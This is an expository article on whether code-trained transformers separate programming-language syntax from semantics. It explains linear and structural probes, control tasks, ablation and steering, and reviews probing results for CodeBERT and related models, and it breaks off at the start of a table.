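# Do code-trained transformers represent programming-language syntax and semantics separately? Evidence from internal representations

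## What would it mean to represent syntax and semantics separately?

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and many of them learn from large collections of source code. A transformer turns each piece of a program into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before predicting what comes next. Researchers can inspect these numbers to investigate whether they encode a program's grammatical form (its syntax) separately from its meaning (its semantics), or whether they reflect only which words often occur together in code.

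Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because "syntax", "semantics" and "separately" each have more than one meaning. A five-line Python function is enough to distinguish these meanings.

### One function, described four ways

```python
def total_length(words):
    n = 0
    for w in words:
        n += len(w)
    return n
```

The function adds up the lengths of the items in a list, so `total_length(["tree", "ox"])` returns 6.

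Before Python can run this, it cuts the text into tokens, the smallest units of the language. Python's *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, sets out the rules. The loop header yields `for`, `w`, `in`, `words` and `:`, then a token for the end of the line. The deeper indentation of the next line produces an INDENT token, and the step back to `return` produces a DEDENT, so in Python even the white space at the start of a line carries grammar. At this stage `for`, `w` and `len` all belong to one category, NAME. (Language models have tokenisers of their own, which cut text into common fragments, so `total_length` may reach a model in several pieces.)

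A parser then arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree, or AST. With the labels of Python's *ast*, the standard module for such trees, and some detail left out, the function looks like this:

```
FunctionDef total_length(words)
├─ Assign          n = 0
├─ For
│  ├─ target:      Name w
│  ├─ iter:        Name words
│  └─ body:        AugAssign +=
│                  ├─ target: Name n
│                  └─ value:  Call
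│                             ├─ func: Name len
│                             └─ args: Name w
└─ Return          Name n
```

Each labelled item is a node. Python's grammar divides most nodes into statements, which do something, and expressions, which have a value. A statement's type is its grammatical kind. For example, the body of `total_length` contains an Assign, a For, an AugAssign and a Return, which are all statements, while the Call and the Names are expressions. Below, "syntax" means which constructs occur in this tree and how they nest.

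Meaning can change while the tree stays almost the same. Replacing `len` with `int` changes the name at one leaf but keeps the tree's shape. On the input `["10", "7"]`, the original returns 3 and the altered version returns 17. The tree can also change without affecting the result. The body `return sum(len(w) for w in words)` has no For or AugAssign node, but it returns the same number as the original for every list of words.

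A program's static semantics is the part of its meaning that follows from the text alone, without running it. The variable `n` holds an integer, because it starts at 0 and `len` returns integers. The `n` in the last line is the same variable as the `n` in the first, because under the rules in Python's *Execution model*, a name that a function assigns anywhere in its body is normally local to the whole body. A loop header counts as an assignment, so `w` is local too. The text doesn't determine the type of `words`, since a list of lists would work as well as a list of strings.

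Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, also count control flow and data dependencies as semantics. In the example, `return n` depends on both `n = 0` and `n += len(w)`, because either line may have supplied the final value (the first one does if the list is empty). These relations are also static, and some are very close to syntax. For instance, the nesting of the tree already shows that `n += len(w)` runs only when the loop has another item, so a researcher who recovers that relation from a model may have recovered only the tree.

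Runtime semantics is what happens when the program runs, including the values that its variables take. For the call on `["tree", "ox"]`:

| Moment | `w` | `n` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | no value yet | 0 |
| After the first pass | "tree" | 4 |
| After the second pass | "ox" | 6 |

The 4 and the 6 do not appear in the source text, so getting them requires carrying out the steps or finding a shortcut that gives the same answer.

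### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. This vector depends only on the token and, in many models, its position. A `for` that opens a loop and a `for` inside a quoted sentence therefore start with almost the same vector, and any other difference between them has to come from later layers.

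Each layer adds two things to the vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention part of the layer, and $f_i^l$ is the output of the feed-forward part. The vector $h_i^l$ is the hidden state, and researchers call the running sum across layers the residual stream.

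Attention moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each token the model can attend to and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens' vectors. At the `w` in `len(w)`, attention could bring in information from `for w in words`, and the hidden state would then encode that this `w` is a loop variable. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the feed-forward part as reading only the current position and writing its result back into the same stream. A single coordinate of a feed-forward layer is a neuron. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a trace of the original word can persist through every layer, alongside what the model has computed about it.

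The last hidden state gives the prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the final state $h_L$, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The objective doesn't include the syntax tree, the types or what the program returned. Tracking all of these would help the model predict tokens such as the one after `return` in the example, where `n` is a much better guess than `w`. But it would also help the model to learn only that `return` is often followed by a name from near the top of the function.

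In decoder models, a position cannot draw on later tokens. The hidden state at `for` cannot reflect the `w in words:` that follows, so it matters which token's hidden state researchers examine. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) names two common choices, the last token of the text and an average over many tokens. Some older code models, such as CodeBERT, are encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole program.

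### Four senses of "separate"

In the weakest sense, syntax and semantics are separate if a researcher can recover each one on its own from the model's hidden states. For example, from the hidden state at the final `n` of `total_length`, one small classifier, or probe, might predict that the token is in a Return statement, and another that the variable holds an integer. If both succeed, the hidden state contains both kinds of information, but the two probes could still be relying on the same coordinates. The program's raw text would also pass this test, given a powerful enough classifier.

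Finding that syntactic and semantic information peak in different layers would be stronger evidence that a model represents them separately. In work on English, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-V3 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and also pairs of paraphrases. They scored how well the model's vectors matched within each kind of pair, from 0 (no relation) to 1. For pairs with the same grammar, the score stayed above 0.7 in every layer when they joined the token vectors end to end. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. For code, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports middle "concept layers" whose vectors change little when someone renames a variable. Syntactic and semantic information can still overlap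 a lot when they peak in different layers, as in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, where both signals were strong.

A third sense of separation is that a layer represents the two kinds of information in different neurons or in different directions. Two properties can have separate directions even when they share neurons. For example, let $s$ be 1 inside a loop and 0 outside, and let $m$ be 1 when a value is an integer and 0 when it is not. Suppose neuron A carries $s + m$ and neuron B carries $s - m$. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither is a "loop neuron". Yet A + B equals $2s$ and A − B equals $2m$, so the properties occupy two perpendicular directions, and one can read or change either property without affecting the other.

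In English, grammar and meaning seem to separate more cleanly into directions than into individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to split sentence vectors into a part for grammar and a part for meaning. They scored how much better each part was than the other at its own task, retrieving sentences that matched in grammar or in meaning. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means that only the intended part succeeded. Sorting neurons into two groups gave scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, and rotating the space first raised them to 0.85 and 0.67. So failing to find separate neurons is weak evidence against separation, at least until someone has also looked for separate directions.

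The most demanding sense is causal and requires that disabling either syntactic or semantic information leave the other intact. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain damage. In a code model, it would mean that removing (ablating) one component disrupts indentation and nesting but not the handling of types, while removing another does the opposite.

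Acevedo and colleagues came fairly close to this with English. They averaged the vectors of sentences that share a grammatical template and removed that direction from each sentence's vector. A probe's accuracy at naming the template fell from 0.85 to 0.10, while the rate at which the right paraphrase ranked among the three nearest sentences rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Removing a "meaning" direction, built from translations into six languages, left template accuracy at 0.85 and cut the paraphrase rate to 0.66. However, on their other measure, the similarity score, removing grammar did weaken the match between paraphrases. They also measured only the edited vectors and did not let the model continue writing with the edit in place, so the result shows what the vectors contain but not how the model uses it.

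These senses support different claims, and meeting one doesn't always mean meeting another. Two properties could lie in perpendicular directions in every layer and still be easiest to read from the same layer. Reading a property from the model's representations shows that the information is present. Finding two properties in distinct layers, neurons or directions shows that the model stores them separately. The only good evidence that the model uses the information is that damaging it changes the model's own predictions.

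### The word itself as a third candidate

A hidden state could also encode something much simpler than syntax or semantics, the token itself. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases in their data share many words, so a part of the vector that finds paraphrases may succeed partly because of this shared vocabulary.

The problem is worse in code because keywords accompany constructs so reliably. Every For node in Python comes with the word `for`. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) asks whether a small Python model responds to the loop or only to the token. Both possibilities predict the same response to ordinary loops. Their predictions differ for a line such as `note = "wait for me"`, which contains the word but no loop, and for `[len(w) for w in words]`, where `for` is a keyword but the tree has a list comprehension and no For statement.

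Constructs without a keyword can also be tied to particular tokens. An AugAssign always contains an operator such as `+=`, and a Call always contains a bracket, so punctuation can identify a construct just as a keyword can. Sometimes the token and the construct can't be separated, so *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) excludes Rust's ownership operators, such as `&`, from the comparison.

According to the surface-statistics hypothesis, which generalises this worry, code models have learnt which tokens and names tend to occur together, and this is enough to predict ordinary code without modelling grammar or behaviour. An apparent representation of a loop or an integer would then be a summary of these regularities, and it should mislead the model whenever familiar words appear in unfamiliar roles.

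Python's built-ins are an especially awkward example of semantics, though researchers sometimes use them because they are manageable. Built-ins are the types, functions and exceptions that Python supplies without an import, such as `int`, `list`, `len` and `print`. In nearly all real code, `len` means the length function, so a neuron that responds to that meaning and one that responds to the three letters behave identically. Wilam makes the same point about built-ins in general, that the token is nearly sufficient to identify the concept. The meaning of one name is also only a small part of what a program does. If a model treats `for` and `len` differently, that could reflect a split between syntax and semantics, or just a difference between grammar words and vocabulary.

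In Python, what a name refers to can change while the name stays the same. The word `for` is reserved, so `for = 3` is a syntax error. But the names of built-ins are ordinary names, so `list = 3` is legal, and from then on `list` refers to a number in that module. This works because Python looks names up when the program runs and searches a module's own names before the built-in ones. If someone writes `len = int` in the same file, outside the function, `total_length(["10", "7"])` returns 17, even though the function's text and syntax tree are unchanged.

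Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this freedom to test models. They put a line such as `len, print = print, len` above a real function and compared the probabilities models gave to two function bodies, one that accounted for the swap and one that used the names with their usual meanings. Every model in that experiment, all from 2023 or earlier, gave a higher probability to the body that used the usual meanings.

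## How can separation be tested inside a model?

The experiment with swapped built-ins measured only the probabilities that models gave to two pieces of text. A model that never represented the swap would produce the same result as one that represented it but didn't act on it. To tell them apart, researchers have to work with the hidden states, and the available methods provide evidence for different kinds of separation.

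| Method | What the researcher does | Separation it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a small classifier to read a property from hidden states | Each property recoverable on its own; different layers or directions, with extra checks |
| Structural probe | Fits distances between vectors to distances in a syntax tree | The same, for a whole tree |
| Clustering | Groups hidden states without using labels, then compares the groups with known categories | Each property recoverable on its own; different layers |
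| Similarity | Compares the vectors of programs that share form or behaviour | Different layers |
| Ablation | Removes neurons or directions and reruns the model | Causal separation |
| Steering | Adds a direction and reruns the model | Causal separation, if only the intended property changes |

### Linear probes and control tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states carry the type of the statement that each token belongs to. A parser supplies the right answers for as many programs as needed. The researcher runs the code model over them, saves the hidden states and trains a classifier to predict the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

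$$y_i \sim \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$. Each row of the matrix $A$ holds one weight per coordinate and produces a score for one label, $b$ shifts the scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Training changes only $A$ and $b$. The code model stays frozen, and the researcher measures accuracy on programs that the probe hasn't seen.

A probe may achieve high accuracy because the hidden states encode the property in a usable form, or because the probe learnt the task from the labelled examples. To distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang use a control task, which assigns each distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs.

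For example, say the statement-type probe scores 90%. In the control task, every `for` might become a Return, every `len` an Import and every `words` a Break. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each token and recall its label. If it still scores 80%, then

$$\text{selectivity} = 90 - 80 = 10 \text{ points}$$

and the original 90% means little, because a probe that memorises this well could get most of its score by storing the usual statement type for each token. A probe with 88% on the real labels and 45% on the random ones would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

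Hewitt and Liang found contrasts of this kind when they probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for English parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels.

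Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A claim that syntax and semantics peak in different layers could reflect a similar artefact if it is based on accuracy alone.

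In code, even a highly selective probe may not be detecting grammar. A few dozen keywords are enough to solve much of the real task, while the control task requires memorising labels for thousands of names, so a probe that uses only keywords could score well on the real task and badly on the control. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, since a probe may recover random labels attached to words simply because the representation encodes the words, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly it lets one describe the labels, rather than by accuracy. This score reflects how hard the task was to learn as well as the final result.

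### Information that a linear probe misses

These figures favour linear probes, but a linear probe can miss information that is present. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign for code inside a loop and opposite signs for code outside it. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then mean "loop", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "no loop". No weighted sum of the coordinates separates the two groups.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

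They argue that ordinary transformers are better suited to linear probes because the output step and part of the attention mechanism read hidden states linearly, so any information these components use must be linearly available. The argument doesn't cover information that only the nonlinear feed-forward layers use. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, unless a nonlinear probe with its own control task also fails. The same issue arises with syntax trees in code.

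### Structural probes and baselines

A statement-type probe labels tokens one at a time. To look for a whole tree, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used distances. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them. In the tree of `total_length`, the `w` inside `len(w)` is two edges from `len` and six from the `n` in `return n`, although both are close by in the text. The structural probe is a matrix $B$, and training adjusts it until the squared distance

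$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

is as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words. The researcher then links the words into a tree using the shortest predicted distances and counts how many edges match the parser's. (In Hewitt and Manning's English trees every node is a word. An AST also has nodes such as Call with no token of their own, so code needs an adapted version.)

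Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 79.8% of syntax-tree edges from layer 7 of BERT-base, an English encoder. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9%. They also tested an ELMo-style network with random weights in the layer that combines words. The probe recovered 59.8% of edges from that layer and 77.0% from the trained ELMo layer, so training accounted for only about 17 of the 77 points. It recovered 26.8% from ELMo's word vectors without any context.

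A study of code needs the same two baselines. Raw token embeddings show how much information comes from the token alone, and an untrained copy of the network shows how much comes from mixing neighbouring tokens with random weights.

Hewitt and Manning also found that allowing $B$ more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the hidden states had 768 or more. If grammar can be read from such a small subspace, a researcher can check whether a probe for types succeeds outside it. Success would be some evidence for separate directions, but not conclusive evidence, because the model may hold a second copy of the grammar elsewhere. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the method, says that a probe establishes only whether the model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract.

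### Separating the property from the token

Even when a probe beats both baselines, much of its accuracy may come from the token's identity. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this problem when probing for English syntax by subtracting the token's initial embedding from its later hidden states. But later layers can re-encode the token's identity in another form. Checker prompts take a cleaner approach by keeping the token the same and changing the construct.

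Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with the problem by running the test in the opposite direction. Their encoding probe starts from known properties and predicts the hidden state. It is a regression, and they score it by the share of variation in the hidden states that it fails to explain:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Researchers can fit a regression that predicts a model's activations from all the properties, then drop one set of properties, refit and see how much the unexplained share of the variance rises. For example, token identity, statement type and value type might together leave 40% of the variance in a code model's activations unexplained. If the figure is still 40% without statement type, then statement type adds nothing to what the other properties explain, even if an ordinary probe can easily decode it. A rise to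 46% would mean that statement type explains some variance that the other properties do not.

Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT, using static word vectors for the lexical properties and features such as part of speech and depth in the tree for syntax. Dropping either set increased the unexplained share in every layer, and dropping the lexical set increased it more. So BERT's hidden states contain syntactic information beyond what the words supply, but the words account for more of the variation.

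They also show why comparing the accuracies of two ordinary probes is risky. In a speech model that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in those layers. Likewise, if a probe decodes statement types with 95% accuracy and value types with 70%, that does not necessarily mean syntax is more prominent than semantics.

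The encoding probe has its own weaknesses. Shen and colleagues' version is linear, and a set of properties can seem more important because it has more dimensions or richer detail. The probe also doesn't change the model, so it can't show which properties the model uses.

### Comparing whole programs

Clustering and similarity analyses don't train on labels, so they can't learn the task themselves. A clustering algorithm groups nearby hidden states, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match statement types, value types or just tokens. But the groups reflect whatever varies most across the hidden states. A property that occupies a few directions out of hundreds can be easy to decode without forming visible clusters, so the absence of clusters is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

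Similarity tests need well-chosen pairs of programs. Renaming `n` to `total` throughout `total_length` changes three tokens but not the behaviour, while replacing `len` with `int` changes only one token but alters the behaviour. If a layer's vectors mostly follow the tokens, replacing `len` should move them less than renaming `n` does. If they follow behaviour, the renaming should move them less. A finding that renaming barely moves the vectors is much weaker evidence on its own, because most of the text hasn't changed.

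The scoring method also affects the result. Acevedo and colleagues took sentences that were nearest neighbours in one set and checked how highly their partners ranked as neighbours in the other. They chose this method because earlier work had found that a common linear measure gave very weak signals in spaces with many dimensions. They also found that averaging the token vectors, instead of joining them end to end, lowered the score for pairs with the same grammar and raised it for paraphrases. Averaging discards word order, which grammar depends on and paraphrases often change, so the same model can look more syntactic or more semantic depending on how the researcher combines its token vectors.

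### Ablation and steering

In ablation and steering, researchers change the hidden states and let the model carry on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the approach of Elazar and colleagues, who located a property with a probe, removed its directions and measured the change in the model's performance. For a single direction of length 1, $\hat{w}$, the removal is

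$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

which sets the hidden state's component along $\hat{w}$ to zero. To ablate a neuron, a researcher sets its value to zero or to its average.

A test for a double dissociation needs one prediction that depends on syntax and one that depends on types. After `for w in words:`, a working model should predict a new line and deeper indentation, and after `n +=` it should predict something numeric. If the model represents syntax and types separately, removing a direction for one should damage only the matching prediction. The experiment also needs a control for general damage. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the direction for the wrong grammatical template, similarity also fell. The drop was smaller than with the right template in most conditions, but it was large in the middle layers when they joined the token vectors. They do not explain that effect.

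Removing one direction may not remove the information. Jiang (2026) gives an example in *Refit the Probe*. If a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate, setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Jiang found the same result in small models trained to track simple quantities, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A refitted probe regained its original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

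The models needed the information even on tasks where deleting the probe's direction had little effect. On two of the three tasks, they lost less than 5% of their accuracy after this deletion, which many researchers would take as evidence that they didn't need the information. Jiang then removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 directions. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, this removed between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 4%. Refitting the probe once after the first deletion would have been enough to cast doubt on the conclusion that the models didn't need the information.

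Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer, to track bracket depth. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most harm at layer 7. This matters for claims about separation by layer, because the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where the model depends on it most.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

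$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If adding an "integer" direction makes the model predict integer operations and leaves its indentation alone, that is evidence for a separate and usable representation of type. It shows that the direction can change the prediction, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs it. Neither is foolproof. Jiang cites earlier work in which an intervention changed the output through a pathway that was normally dormant.

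### How often does decodable information go unused?

Several recent studies of language models show that information a probe can decode can have little effect on what the model does. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts were linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the corresponding directions often only weakly controlled predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for a probe that separates true from false statements, the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen partly by how active they were.

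Agarwal and colleagues measured how well probes recovered syntax trees from 32 models and how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Over the full benchmark, probe accuracy didn't significantly predict the models' accuracy. They also checked whether a probe recovered the one edge that mattered for a sentence, such as the link from subject to verb. Probe success and model success on the same sentence agreed only 40–60% of the time.

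*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, which examine components such as layers, neurons and circuits, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

These rates look similar, but they don't measure how often the two kinds of evidence disagree about the same property in the same model. The two groups of papers overlap, and "mechanistic" here includes many observational studies, as only 19% of the research used interventions. Graichen and colleagues also suspect that journals and conferences favour positive results.

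They do find a mismatch between probing and behaviour. Models did clearly better on some grammatical phenomena than on others. On one English benchmark, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for most phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. Probes' success rates did not show comparable differences. If probes succeed about equally often whether or not models handle a phenomenon well, a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has mastered it.

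## What can probes recover about syntax trees and about control and data flow?

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups applied these methods to models trained on code, and most studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both are 12-layer encoders with 12 attention heads per layer and 768-dimensional hidden states, trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and comments in six programming languages. GraphCodeBERT was also given the data flow between variables during training, so a good score on data flow is less surprising for it than for CodeBERT.

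### Attention and distances in CodeBERT

*What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) looked for syntax trees in these two models in three ways. Unlike the tree drawn for `total_length` above, its trees keep every token as a leaf, so the `for` and `in` of a loop header both appear and share a parent.

Wan and colleagues first examined attention. For each head, they took the pairs of tokens with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share that had the same parent in the AST, counting adjacent tokens as non-matches. The share was 67.25% in CodeBERT's best head and 59% in GraphCodeBERT's. This is fairly weak evidence, because each figure comes from the best of 144 heads and has no baseline, and two tokens a few places apart will often share a parent anyway. Wan and colleagues also left the effect of the 0.3 threshold for later work.

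Next they trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to predict distances between tokens in the AST. They scored it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted distances put the token pairs in the right order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For Python, the correlation was 0.85 at layer 5 of CodeBERT and 0.86 at layer 5 of GraphCodeBERT. But it was already 0.60 for CodeBERT's input embeddings, before any layer had moved information between tokens, and 0.69 after one layer.

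The third test involved no training on syntax trees. Wan and colleagues measured how much each token's vector or attention pattern differed from its neighbour's, cut the code at the largest difference, and repeated this on each piece until only single tokens remained. They compared the resulting tree with the parser's using F1, which combines the share of predicted groups that are correct with the share of true groups that were predicted. CodeBERT scored 45.4 out of 100 and GraphCodeBERT 51.3. Always cutting off the first token scored 26.4, and CodeBERT's input embeddings scored 19.1.

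This procedure has an advantage over the probe because it can't learn grammar from labelled examples. It still involves some selection, because the published scores are for the best choice of layer, head and distance measure. The best choices all used attention patterns, which gave better trees than the hidden states did.

### Rebuilding a whole labelled tree

A tree built by repeated cutting has two branches at every node and no labels, so it might group `n += len(w)` correctly without showing that the group is an assignment. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022) tried to recover the labels and the full branching as well. They converted the tree into lists of facts about tokens and the gaps between them, because nodes such as `assignment` have no token, and so no hidden state, of their own.

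They illustrate the conversion with a block that contains two statements, `selected = element` and `break`:

```
block
├─ expression_statement
│  └─ assignment
│     ├─ selected
│     ├─ =
│     └─ element
└─ break_statement
   └─ break
```

The conversion first gives every node exactly two children. A node with one child merges with that child, so `expression_statement` and `assignment` become a single node with both names. A node with three children gets a filler node, written ∅. Here the two children of `assignment` are `selected` and ∅, and the children of ∅ are `=` and `element`. The conversion removes any node that leads only to a single token, such as `break_statement`, and moves its label to the token.

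Each gap between neighbouring tokens now corresponds to one node, the lowest one that sits above both tokens. The height of that node goes into a list $d$ and its label into a list $c$:

| Gap | Height ($d$) | Label ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | 2 | expression_statement + assignment |
| `=` and `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element` and `break` | 3 | block |

A third list, $u$, holds the labels that moved onto tokens. It is empty except for `break`, which has `break_statement`.

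These lists are enough to rebuild the tree. The largest height is 3, so the first cut falls between `element` and `break`, and the top node is a block. The largest height in the left piece is 2, so the second cut separates `selected` from the rest, and the node there gets the merged label. The last cut separates `=` from `element`. Deleting the filler node and splitting the merged labels then restores the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so a probe that predicted 9, 4 and 20 instead of 2, 1 and 3 would produce the same tree.

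To predict the lists, the probe first projects each hidden state onto a smaller space using a matrix $B$, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The predicted height for the gap before token $i$ is the squared distance between the two projected neighbours:

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2$$

The probe also learns one vector per label. To label the gap between two neighbouring tokens, it takes the difference between their projected states and chooses the gap label whose vector has the largest dot product with that difference. It chooses a token's own label in the same way, using that token's projected state. The probe trains on 20,000 functions per language.

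A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match those of a true node. Suppose the probe finds the block and the expression statement above, mislabels the assignment as an augmented assignment, and misses the break statement. Two of its three predicted nodes are correct, and it has found two of the four true nodes, so its F1 is 0.57.

| Model | Training text | Python | JavaScript | Go |
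|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input embeddings | code | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | none for the layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | English | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERTa | code | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 (encoder) | code | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | code | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | code and data flow | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The scores are F1 at each model's best layer. For Python, that was layer 4 in GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERTa, layer 5 in CodeBERT and RoBERTa, and layer 7 in CodeT5. CodeBERTa has 6 layers and the others have 12. Both baselines score less than half of CodeBERT's F1 in Python, so the probe isn't parsing from token identity alone, and mixing neighbouring tokens at random adds almost nothing.

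RoBERTa was trained on English text, yet its hidden states gave slightly better Python trees than those of CodeBERT, which was trained on code. In Python, RoBERTa's improvement over the network with random layers was about four-fifths of GraphCodeBERT's. Perhaps a model of English learns general skills, such as matching brackets and grouping neighbouring words, that carry over to code. Or perhaps any trained encoder records enough about each token's surroundings for the probe to learn Python's grammar from its 20,000 examples. In either case, most of what this probe recovers doesn't require a model that has learnt programming-language syntax, though about 7 points of F1 in Python do seem to require one.

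Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado also varied the size of the projected space from 8 to 512 dimensions. In all the models and languages, the probe worked best with 64 to 128 dimensions, or 8% to 17% of the hidden state. They call this smaller space a syntactic subspace and conclude that models store syntax compactly.

I think the number reflects the probe as much as the model. The rows of $B$ must be perpendicular, so as $B$ approaches 768 rows, it can do little except rotate the hidden states. The predicted heights then depend on everything in the vectors, including variable names. A probe without this constraint could shrink the coordinates it didn't need, and the performance of Hewitt and Manning's unconstrained probe levelled off at large sizes.

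Finding a small subspace that is sufficient for recovering syntax also doesn't show that the model represents syntax separately from meaning. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado didn't test whether syntax can also be recovered from outside the subspace, or whether types and data flow can be recovered from inside it. They leave what the remaining dimensions encode to future work.

### A misspelled type as a test of semantics

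A year before these tree probes, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) tested syntax and semantics side by side in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* They trained linear probes on Java methods for four tasks, with BERT, which was trained on English, as the baseline. The syntactic task was to identify which of 20 AST node types a token had. The semantic task was to detect whether a method contained a misspelled primitive type, such as `flaot` for `float`. The other two tasks were to predict the method's length and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its control flow.

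| Model | Node type | Misspelled type | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| BERT | 89.9% | 86.9% | 76.1% | 42.7% |
| CodeBERT | 89.5% | 93.9% | 68.2% | 41.4% |
| CodeBERTa | 92.6% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 85.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 46.7% |

BERT beat two of the three code models at predicting node types. Karmakar and Robbes suggest that GraphCodeBERT did badly because the prediction is made from a single token, without the data-flow context the model had in training. If so, the probe may have needed little more than the token's identity, which would make the task weak evidence about whether the models represent syntax trees.

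The misspelling task is arguably semantic. Java's grammar allows any name where a type is expected, so `flaot x;` parses as a declaration. The compiler rejects it later, when it finds no type called `flaot`. The error therefore concerns what the name refers to, which is part of static semantics.

But the probe could also detect the error from spelling alone, without any concept of a type. `flaot` almost never occurs in code or in English, and a model's tokeniser will probably split it into unusual fragments. I think this explains most of the result, given that a model trained only on English reached 87%. Code models do have a real advantage on the task, and GraphCodeBERT's probe did better with 100 training examples than BERT's did with 10,000. We would expect this if GraphCodeBERT had seen `float` spelled correctly many thousands of times.

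A better test would use only correctly spelled words. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, included one when they expanded the study to 15 tasks and eight code models. They replaced a Java keyword with another from the same category, such as `double` with `int`, and asked a linear probe to pick out the altered methods. Some of the other tasks are also useful for comparison:

| Task | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
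|---|---|---|---|
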